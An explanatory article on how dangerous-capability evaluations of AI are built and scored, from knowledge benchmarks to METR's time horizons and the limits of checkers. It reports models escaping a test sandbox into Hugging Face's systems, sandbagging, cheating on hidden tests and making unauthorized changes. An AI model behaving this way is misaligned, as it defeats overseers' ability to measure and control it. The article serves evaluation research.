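# Should Dangerous-Capability Evaluations of AI Test Knowledge of the World or Success at Goals?

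## What is the choice between testing knowledge and testing success?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause serious harm or help someone cause it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) shaped much of the current practice. It lists nine abilities to test for, including breaking into computer systems, acquiring weapons, manipulating people and escaping onto other machines. The paper focuses on very large harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

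Evaluators can look for such an ability in two broad ways. They can question the model about the part of the world where the harm would happen, or they can give the model, or a person using it, a task and check whether the intended outcome occurs. The two methods sometimes produce different results for the same model, and someone then has to decide which result to act on.

The company that built the model usually runs these tests. Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could replace a developer's own testing, since its staff know the design and have the deepest access, but they also wanted outside researchers and independent auditors involved. Companies now use outside evaluators, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that these evaluators often get limited access and little time. Governments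 test models too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examines leading systems before and after release.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on the results of dangerous-capability evaluations. Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires testers to tell senior leadership about any model that crosses a critical threshold, and senior leadership must approve the safeguards before deployment. In the European Union, Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to test them, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to a model or recalling it, start on 2 August 2026,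 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### The two kinds of test, and what lies between them

Suppose a petrol generator starts, runs for a few minutes and cuts out because a vent in the fuel cap is blocked. Air cannot get into the tank, so a vacuum builds up and fuel stops flowing. An examiner wants to know whether an AI model could deal with this problem.

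The examiner might ask which faults make an engine run briefly and then stall, or ask the model to predict what will happen if the owner loosens the cap and starts the engine again. (It should keep running.) Both are knowledge tests, which score what a model knows, explains or predicts about a domain or its surroundings without requiring it to make anything happen. The prediction is probably harder, because the model has to work out what an action would do and can't get the answer from a memorised list of faults.

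Alternatively, the examiner could give the model control of a robot arm and a toolbox, come back in an hour and check whether the generator is running. This is a goal-achievement test, which scores whether a model brings about a specified result over several steps. The model could pass without being able to explain the vent, for example by swapping parts until something worked. A model that could explain the vent perfectly might still fail because it lost track of what it had already tried or stripped a bolt. In its classification of biology tests, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly separates tests of whether a model knows how to carry out a step from tests of whether it can carry out the step independently.

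Many current evaluations fall between testing knowledge and testing success. A troubleshooting question describes a job that has already gone wrong and what has been tried so far, and the model has to say what to do next. The answer is still only words, but it may not be in a textbook. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, consider a virology test like this substantially more informative about real danger than textbook-style question sets.

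A written plan goes further, because the examiner asks for the whole repair procedure and a mechanic grades it. The mechanic can judge only whether the plan should work, since nobody has tried it on the generator. In a simulated task the model does act, but only inside software. UK AISI runs simulated computer attacks of this kind, and in spring 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attacks from beginning to end. Such a task is a goal-achievement test except that the goal lies inside the simulation, and a simulated generator has only the faults its programmer thought of.

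An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the standard design, in which one group gets the model, a control group gets only web search, and both attempt the same steps. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a study of this kind in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and biodefence experts graded the plans.

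An uplift study measures the success of a person using the model, not of the model itself. Say 30 of 100 novices fix the generator using a search engine, and 60 of 100 fix it with the model's help. That gap of 30 depends heavily on who took part. It might vanish with professional mechanics, because nearly all of them would have managed anyway. It might also vanish with people who ask vague questions or ignore good advice, even though the model is exactly the same. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends at least three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition helps show whether the participants contributed any judgement or just passed along what the model wrote.

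### Two routes to harm

Which test looks relevant depends a good deal on how one expects the harm to happen. A person who means to do harm might take advice from a model, or the model might carry out the harmful steps itself, either because a user told it to or in pursuit of a goal nobody asked it to pursue.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a person climbing a ladder towards a harmful outcome. The person starts with some rungs in place, such as money, training or a laboratory, and a model can add others. On the advice route, the model mostly adds information, so knowledge tests seem relevant as a first check. A model that cannot tell why a procedure fails is unlikely to rescue a novice whose procedure has failed. But the danger depends on whether the model adds the rungs the person is missing, and a model that can explain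 uranium enrichment does not supply the centrifuges. Uplift studies therefore seem to be the more direct check.

When a model acts by itself, no human is there to keep at the task or notice mistakes. A model could know an enormous amount about computer networks and still pose little danger of this sort if it loses track of its task after ten steps. Testing whether models achieve goals therefore seems the obvious choice, and a recent case supports that. According to CSIS, which draws on OpenAI's preliminary account, models undergoing an internal security evaluation in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. They exploited a previously unknown flaw, gained wider privileges and moved from system to system. Questions about any one of those steps would not have shown whether the models could carry out the whole sequence.

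The routes overlap. A criminal can hand a whole job to an AI agent, and Shevlane and colleagues point out that a model that lacks a skill might hire people who have it. Knowledge that has little to do with chemistry or code also matters on the autonomous route. Their list of dangerous capabilities includes situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, including whether it is being tested. They include it because a model that can recognise a test can behave differently in one.

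The standard for adequate testing also differs. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that for misuse, evaluators only need to be better than the likely attackers at finding what a model can do. For a model acting on its own, evaluators would have to be as good at drawing out its abilities as the model is at using them, and nobody knows how to check whether they are.

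### What a score can mean

Both kinds of test are mainly meant to measure capability (what a model can do when it tries) rather than propensity (what it tends to do). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks and could produce the best schedule, but tends not to because it favours people of a certain age or gender. The paper also draws a formal distinction, in which more of a capability should never lower a model's chance of success at a task, while a tendency can be too strong or too weak. For example, a reckless system fails at some decisions and an overcautious one fails at others.

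High capability and bad tendencies can appear together even in routine office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks. The models reached the goal in 89.2% of runs, but in 12.8% of those successes they also made an unauthorized change. Ambiguous instructions account for much of this, though the rate was still 4.1% on unambiguous tasks. A score that counted only goals reached would have missed these changes. Dangerous-capability evaluations mostly set propensity aside deliberately. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. Propensity can still distort the results, because a model may deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

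Even with a fully cooperative model, the score depends on elicitation, which is the effort evaluators make, through prompts, tools or further training, to bring out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart cite the case of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of a common class of software flaw in one security test. Another team then built a new scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, and the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. The model and the results are old, but it is still true that a success proves the ability is there, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

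The Frontier Model Forum describes some evaluations as establishing an upper bound on a model's capabilities, but Barnett and Thiergart deny that any test can do so. They seem right in principle, since no one can rule out a better scaffold later. In practice, evaluators settle for a weaker standard. The EU's code of practice, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what potential misusers could achieve.

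In educational and psychological testing, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. If the longest option in a multiple-choice test on generators is always the right one, a model can score full marks and know nothing about engines. Bengio and colleagues warn that similar shortcuts inflate scores on multiple-choice tests. Shortcuts also affect goal-achievement tests. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents that look up the benchmark's answers or exploit the scoring code. Similarly, a model asked to get a generator running could rewire the "running" light without fixing the engine. Repeating the test does not help, because a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still miss much of the ability in question, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out.

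Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts a later outcome that matters. A written exam for mechanics has it if the people with high marks go on to fix more machines. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, notes that it can fail, since halving a model's score for toxic language does not necessarily halve the harm done. A test can also forecast well without measuring the right thing. A vocabulary quiz might predict success at generator repairs fairly well, because stronger models are better at nearly everything.

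Nobody wants to observe the outcome that matters for dangerous capabilities, so researchers have to check their forecasts against safer stand-in tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that a stand-in should first predict performance on similar tasks, for example by explaining more than a quarter of the variation in held-out results. That is a modest threshold, and meeting it would not show that the stand-in also predicts performance on the dangerous task.

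### The case for each

The first argument for knowledge tests is speed. UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* describes asking a model hundreds of questions to assess it quickly, whereas a large study with human participants can take months, by which time the developer may have a newer model. Anyone can put the same questions to every model, and Ho and Berg regard question sets as the only evaluations that allow easy numerical comparison across companies and over time. They also think a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, while a high score is hard to interpret. Knowledge tests may also serve as precursor evaluations, which test a component ability to give warning before the dangerous ability appears. If a model must know how something works before it can do it, questions should detect the danger first. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that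 evaluators can rely on this order, since the component ability and the dangerous one might appear together.

The argument for goal-achievement tests is that they measure something closer to the harm itself. It takes fewer assumptions to conclude that a model could break into a real network if it has broken into a practice one than if it has done well on a security exam. These tests also capture abilities that questions tend to miss, such as noticing and recovering from a mistake partway through a task. If a model succeeds by honest means, that settles whether it has the ability, at least for that task. However, these tests take time and money, and some are dangerous to run. Bengio and colleagues note that testing for some dangerous capabilities might mean prompting a model to do dangerous things, and the models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

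## How is each kind of test built and scored?

### Writing the questions

A knowledge test starts with a guess about what someone would need to know to cause harm. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), probably the best-known public example, is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), academics and consultants worked out how each kind of attack might proceed, then wrote questions that an attacker might run into along the way. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

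A thorough quiz about weapons would double as a study guide, so WMDP tests a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Its questions cover closely related knowledge, such as things an attacker would have to learn first, or one component of a larger job. Experts flagged questions that still seemed too sensitive, and the team removed them.

Li and colleagues could partly check whether the stand-in works. They gave two small open models the 122 biology questions that the clean-up had left unpublishable. Both models did about as well on these as on the public questions, before and after the researchers used a training method to remove hazardous knowledge from them. This is decent evidence for the stand-in, at least in biology and for small models. But the withheld questions also tested only knowledge, so the comparison can't show whether a model could use it. Like Ho and Berg, Li and colleagues find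 a low score more informative than a high one, since a model may have the knowledge and still be unable to combine it into a working sequence of steps.

A program takes whichever of the four letters the model gives the highest probability as its answer, then calculates the share of questions answered correctly. A model that knows nothing therefore scores about 25%. One of the small models scored 65.5% on the biology questions before the stripping and 29.3% afterwards. Because the program reads the probabilities directly, a model can't avoid a question by refusing to answer. The first release had 4,157 questions. The version now in use has 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models.

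LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, was built to test whether models could help with everyday biology research. Its questions cover reading figures, looking things up in databases, planning experiments and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For the questions about mistakes, the writers put an error into a published protocol and asked the model to find it. Ho and Berg doubt that invented errors resemble the ones people make in the lab. They also point out that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

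*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), written by some of the original team, concedes other weaknesses in the first version. That version used multiple choice to make grading easier and showed models each figure by itself, when a researcher would see it inside a paper. The new version has more than 1,900 tasks, most of which require a free-form answer. For questions about figures, the model may get the image, the whole paper, or nothing, in which case it has to find the paper first. Experts who had doctorates or were studying for one wrote most of the questions about the literature, and reviewers checked that only the intended source contained the answers. In the troubleshooting tasks, the model may name only one error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes, one of which may happen to be right.

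Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower on the new version than on the old one, depending on the model and the type of task. The protocols also got longer and the files harder to find, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from moving away from multiple choice.

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, comes closest to practical laboratory work. It consists of troubleshooting questions about failed experiments, often with an image. The writers aimed for questions that nobody could answer with a web search, drawing on know-how that people pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Cai's *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* reports that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o matched the median expert.

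Cai also describes the test as limited because it covers only a single exchange. The model receives all the relevant information at once, gives one answer and gets no feedback on whether the experiment worked. A person in a laboratory has to notice which information is relevant and have the manual skill to do the work. Uplift studies try to settle whether good answers lead to success in the laboratory.

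### Selecting every true statement

The Virology Capabilities Test gives credit only when a test-taker selects every true statement in a list and no false ones. This strict scoring probably explains much of why expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on problems in their own field.

Suppose a question describes the stalling generator and lists five statements about it, such as that the fuel filter is clogged, or that the engine will keep running with the cap loosened. A mechanic marks each statement true or false, and is right 90% of the time on each one. If the five judgements are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right is

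$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

so a mechanic who is right about nine statements in ten gets a score of 59%. Someone who flips a coin for each statement gets the whole question right with probability $0.5^5$, or about 3%. On a question with four options, the same person would score 25%. This low floor is the main attraction of the format, since a model can't get far by guessing or by ruling out silly options.

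The same arithmetic can convert a score on whole questions into accuracy on individual statements. If every question had five statements, the experts' score of 22.1% would mean judging about 74% of statements correctly, and a model's score of 44% would mean judging about 85% correctly. So a model can get twice the experts' score without knowing nearly twice as much. The formula also assumes that answers to the statements are independent. But a virologist who misreads the whole situation will get several statements wrong together, and one who reads it correctly will get several right together, so exact matches are somewhat more common than the formula predicts.

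### Saturation and leaked answers

A test saturates when models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated, but the Virology Capabilities Test was not. According to Cai, many biology evaluations are now "pretty much saturated".

Knowledge tests become less useful once they are saturated, meaning that every leading model scores high. If Li and colleagues are right, the useful result on WMDP is a low score, because it suggests that a model can't help much, while a high score is ambiguous. After saturation, evaluators no longer get that reassurance about any leading model. They can write harder questions, as they did for LAB-Bench, but they then have to keep doing it.

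A high score might also mean that the answers leaked. Anyone can download WMDP, so its answer key may end up in a model's training data, and the model may remember it. The usual protection is to keep some questions private. If a model does much better on the public questions than on similar private ones, it has probably memorised some answers. LABBench2 guards against memorisation by asking for obscure entries in specialised databases that a model is unlikely to remember from training.

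Evaluators can also easily check for giveaways, such as the right option always being the longest, by showing the model the four options without the question. If it still scores clearly above 25%, something in the options is giving the answer away.

Scores can also be too low. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* lists refusals that graders counted as wrong answers. It also cites a case where OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should get science questions wrong on purpose because it expected a penalty for doing too well. Evaluators have to rule out both problems before treating a low score as reassuring.

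### Building a test of success

To test whether a model can achieve a goal, an examiner gives it an **environment** to act in and a written **goal**. For software tasks, the environment is usually a sealed virtual computer with files, programs and perhaps a network. The goal might be to make a program run twice as fast without changing its output.

A language model only produces text, so the **scaffold** turns that text into action. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. This loop may repeat a few times or several thousand. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, tries different scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fixes any obvious problems. It then runs the model on a larger set of tasks. The two sets are separate because a scaffold tuned on the real test could end up fitting those particular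 tasks.

Every run has a **budget** of time, money or tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), and this budget can decide the result. In the security tests that the log-analysis paper cites, agents' performance improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their token budget, across several orders of magnitude. An agent may therefore fail such a test only because its budget ran out.

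Because models behave differently from one attempt to the next, evaluators run each task several times and have to choose how to combine the results. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a task on each attempt. Over five attempts, it will succeed at least once about 67% of the time and every time about 0.03% of the time. The 20% average is a poor guide both for judging the risk from an attacker who can retry without penalty, where the 67% matters, and for an airline that wants a dependable booking agent, where the 0.03% matters.

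Finally, an **automatic check** decides whether the run succeeded. It might run hidden tests on the model's code or compare the answer with a stored one. In a capture-the-flag task, it looks for the hidden string. If no simple rule works, another language model may judge the result. Automatic checks make it practical to score a thousand runs, but they limit the test to goals that a program can recognise as met.

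### METR's time horizon

A 60% success rate on a set of tasks means little to someone who has never seen the tasks, so METR converts its results into a length of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks that the model should have a 50% chance of completing.

To get the human times, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks under the same conditions as the models, and averages the times of those who succeed. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. If it has no reliable times for a task, it relies on estimates. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula in a March post on its modelling assumptions:

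$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's predicted chance of success and $t$ is the time the task takes a human. The fit produces two numbers for each model. One is $h$, the 50% horizon. The other is $\beta$, the slope, which controls how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is exactly one half. Rearranging the formula gives the 80% horizon:

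$$h \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

OpenAI's GPT-5 is a useful example, though an old one. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original figures for it, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers imply a slope of about 0.81, and the formula then gives these predictions:

| Time the task takes a human | Predicted chance that GPT-5 succeeds |
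|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 10 hours | 23% |

GPT-5's 80% horizon is 25 minutes, far shorter than its 50% horizon of 137 minutes, because its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Halving a task's length multiplies the model's odds of success by only about 1.76. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% means raising the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, which takes about two and a half halvings. If each halving had multiplied the odds by 4, the 80% horizon would have been about 68 minutes. The 80% horizon is more useful to anyone who needs a model to work reliably. For an attacker who can keep trying, even the 50% horizon may understate what the model can do.

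The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, though people often misread it as how long a model can work by itself. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a programmer who already knows the code would be quicker. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and computer security, so the figure doesn't transfer to laboratory work, for example.

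By spring 2026 this test was saturating too. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were meant to take people 16 hours or more, and that METR called estimates above 16 hours unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

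METR responded by adding tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in its original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's new evidence on public models. On the original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months, and the update shows that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

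The models did worse on the update's hard-to-score tasks. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America. They were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. This is a concern for anyone who relies on automatically checked tests, because those tests favor the kind of task that models practice most, since training by trial and error works best where a program can check the answer.

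### How firm the horizon is

The trend in METR's time horizons looks much more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But the horizons themselves rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts. METR averages only the successful attempts, which can make a task that half the people fail look shorter than it should.

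METR's own checks on the spring data mostly pointed the opposite way, toward shorter horizons. Its time estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high, since the most extreme values in noisy data usually are, and one rough correction would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%. The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models themselves had not changed.

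METR found that better results on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. Its formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them, which flattens the fitted curve. As a check, METR replaced every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could now drop more steeply. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, as expected with better results.

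METR also checked whether leaked tasks had inflated its results. About 15% of its tasks are public, and leaving them out changed the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10% for most models. For Opus 4.6, the horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR traced nearly all of the difference to a few machine-learning tasks of a kind the model is generally good at. The drop was therefore probably due to luck in the choice of tasks rather than leakage, but it shows that a few tasks can substantially change the headline figure.

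Time horizons are also a somewhat inconsistent unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks hardly got harder for the models as human completion time rose from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

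### Shortcuts in the checker

All of this holds only if a model that passes a test has actually done the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer.

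The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gives a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours, and discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not trust any of these figures. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

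Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked for similar cases in 2,385 records of agents working on 15 benchmarks. They flagged a record if the benchmark had a shortcut or a faulty grader and the agent got credit it hadn't earned by the intended route. On Frontier Science, which is supposed to test scientific reasoning, they flagged 331 of 494 passing runs (67%), usually because the agent had found the paper the question came from and copied the solution. They flagged 24 of 36 runs on AutoLab, and none on five other benchmarks.

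For five of the benchmarks, the researchers looked only at runs that already seemed suspicious, so the rates for those five don't describe the whole benchmark. The detector was a language model with a fixed set of instructions. On 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science runs, it missed nine of the 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two other runs, so the 67% is probably too low.

Shao and colleagues measure how much a shortcut inflates a score by subtracting the score without the shortcut from the score with it. On Frontier Science, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 out of 1, and the others averaged 0.403, a gap of 0.447. That was the smallest gap among the five cases where they could make this comparison. The largest was 1.00, on the WildClawBench benchmark, where the grader had given full marks to an empty submission.

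Other shortcuts look like good work. In one test the researchers built, an agent had to infer which variables in a dataset caused which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A method that assumed this order scored 0.639, while the same method without the assumption scored 0.018. Another test timed a program but used the same inputs for the warm-up and the measured run. The agent's program saved its answers during the warm-up and looked them up during the measured run. Good programmers routinely store results for reuse, so a reviewer who read only the submitted code could easily have approved it.

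A model that reaches the goal by an unexpected route can still show a dangerous ability, since a real attacker wouldn't care about the test's rules. If the worry is that someone will get help finding a dangerous procedure, a model that can track down the right paper is worrying, even if it did none of the reasoning that Frontier Science was meant to test. Likewise, a model that breaks into its own grading system has shown some skill at breaking into systems. But the score then measures a different ability from the one in its label, and the shortcut may not exist outside the test, as when a test gives full control of a network in return for an empty file, which no real network would do.

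### Failures that are not the model's fault

Errors in the test can also hide ability, which is the more dangerous mistake if someone plans to treat a failure as reassurance. The log-analysis paper examines τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers while following a written policy. A task counts as passed only if the agent succeeds on all five attempts. The researchers ran 13 models and looked for tasks that nearly all of them failed, and for tasks where the stronger models did worse than the weaker ones. They then used language models to read the records and checked the flagged tasks by hand.

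Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer contradicted the policy that the agent had to follow. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original score underestimated the agents by about half. The average score on the faulty tasks must have been below 2%, which means that agents almost never passed one of them five times in a row.

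Smaller faults in the scaffold or the grader are common. A scoring bug in one of METR's task collections lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, an overly strict margin for numerical answers lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 17%. In some benchmarks, half or more of the failed tasks involved errors in using tools, and supplying a missing tool often raised scores by more than 10%. Someone who saw only the pass/fail results would attribute these failures to the model.

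Even when the task is sound and the model passes honestly, the score can miss serious flaws. About half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, would not have satisfied the people who maintain the software. On the airline test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when simulated customers pushed for refunds and upgrades that the policy didn't allow.

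Evaluators can find most of these problems only by reading what the agent did. METR uses keywords and language models to search its records for suspicious runs, and then several people review the results. The thousand or so runs for one model should in theory take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

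## Can a model achieve goals without understanding its world?

If succeeding at a task always required understanding it, every test of goal achievement would also test knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar requirement, that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent was trained or designed, so in principle it covers both language models and robots. How useful it is to an evaluator depends on what "good enough", "wide enough" and "contain" mean.

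### What the theorem states

The environment consists of a finite set of situations, called states, and a set of actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P$. For example, a generator might have the states "cold and off" and "running", and pulling the cord when it is cold and off might start it 30% of the time.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, $n$. A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

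The failure rate, $\delta$, is measured relative to the best possible agent. An agent with $\delta = 0.1$ succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to depth $n$. If the best possible agent achieves a goal half the time, this agent achieves it at least 45% of the time.

A world model is information inside an agent that lets it predict what its actions will lead to. In the theorem, it is an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each probability $P$. Someone who can see only the agent's choices can work out these estimates, with an error of at most

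$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a probability of 0.5, if an agent has $\delta = 0.1$ on goals of depth 51, the error bound is about 0.105, so the estimate must lie between roughly 0.39 and 0.61. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$ might achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but if it does so on goals of depth 501, the bound is 0.1. So even an agent that usually fails must know its environment well if it can maintain that rate on very long goals.

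### How an agent's choices reveal probabilities

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the agent must either press a red button and then see the generator start at most $k$ times in ten pulls from cold, or press a blue button and then see it start more than $k$ times. The agent can't change how often the generator starts, so its only real decision is which button to press.

If each pull works 30% of the time, the chance of at most two starts in ten pulls is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore presses blue when $k$ is 2 and red when $k$ is 3. The questioner raises $k$ one at a time, sees the agent switch at 3, and estimates the probability as $(3 - 0.5)/10 = 0.25$. With 100 pulls, the agent would switch at 30 and the estimate would be 0.295. Deeper goals allow more pulls, so they give more accurate estimates. Each pull adds two sub-goals (get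 back to the cold generator and pull, then see the required result), so a depth of 51 allows only 25 pulls.

A weaker agent might choose the wrong button when the odds are close, but if it did so when they were lopsided, it would exceed its failure rate. With ten pulls and $\delta = 0.5$, the switch could come anywhere from 2 to 4, giving an estimate between 0.15 and 0.35.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this procedure on small agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At a goal depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked well on average. However, these agents already planned with an explicit model they had learned. The experiment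 therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model, but only the theorem supports the claim that agents built without one will acquire one.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that is good at only one job. As stated, it requires competence at every goal up to depth $n$, although the proof uses only $n$ of them. Those goals are strange because, with 25 pulls, the two alternatives together list every possible order of starts and failures, about 34 million in all.

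Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, found a version with much simpler goals, each offering a choice between just two sequences. For example, the agent might have to choose whether its success depends on the engine starting once or failing several times in a row. If each pull starts the engine 30% of the time, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (34%) to one start (30%), but one start to four failures in a row (24%). Those two choices alone place the chance that a pull starts the engine between about 28% and 32%.

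The original proof also requires the agent to see the full state of its environment, which real agents rarely can. Someone repairing a generator, for example, can't see the vacuum in the tank. Cifuentes extended the result to agents with a partial view and to agents that choose at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. An agent that flipped a coin between the two alternatives would get at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. But the goals in this extension concern the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without realising it. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it can achieve them perfectly without knowing the world behind its observations. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if speed counts. These reservations seem serious, because most practical tasks have a time limit and a result that someone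 has to see.

The proof also assumes that the probabilities never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The second assumption excludes irreversible steps, such as stripping a bolt or setting off an alarm that locks an intruder out for good. Because the proof relies on repeated attempts, it doesn't directly cover tasks where the first mistake is final, which probably include many harmful ones.

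Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly. The agent needs to know only which action is best. For example, it can know that opening the choke gives the generator its best chance of starting without knowing whether that chance is 10% or 90%.

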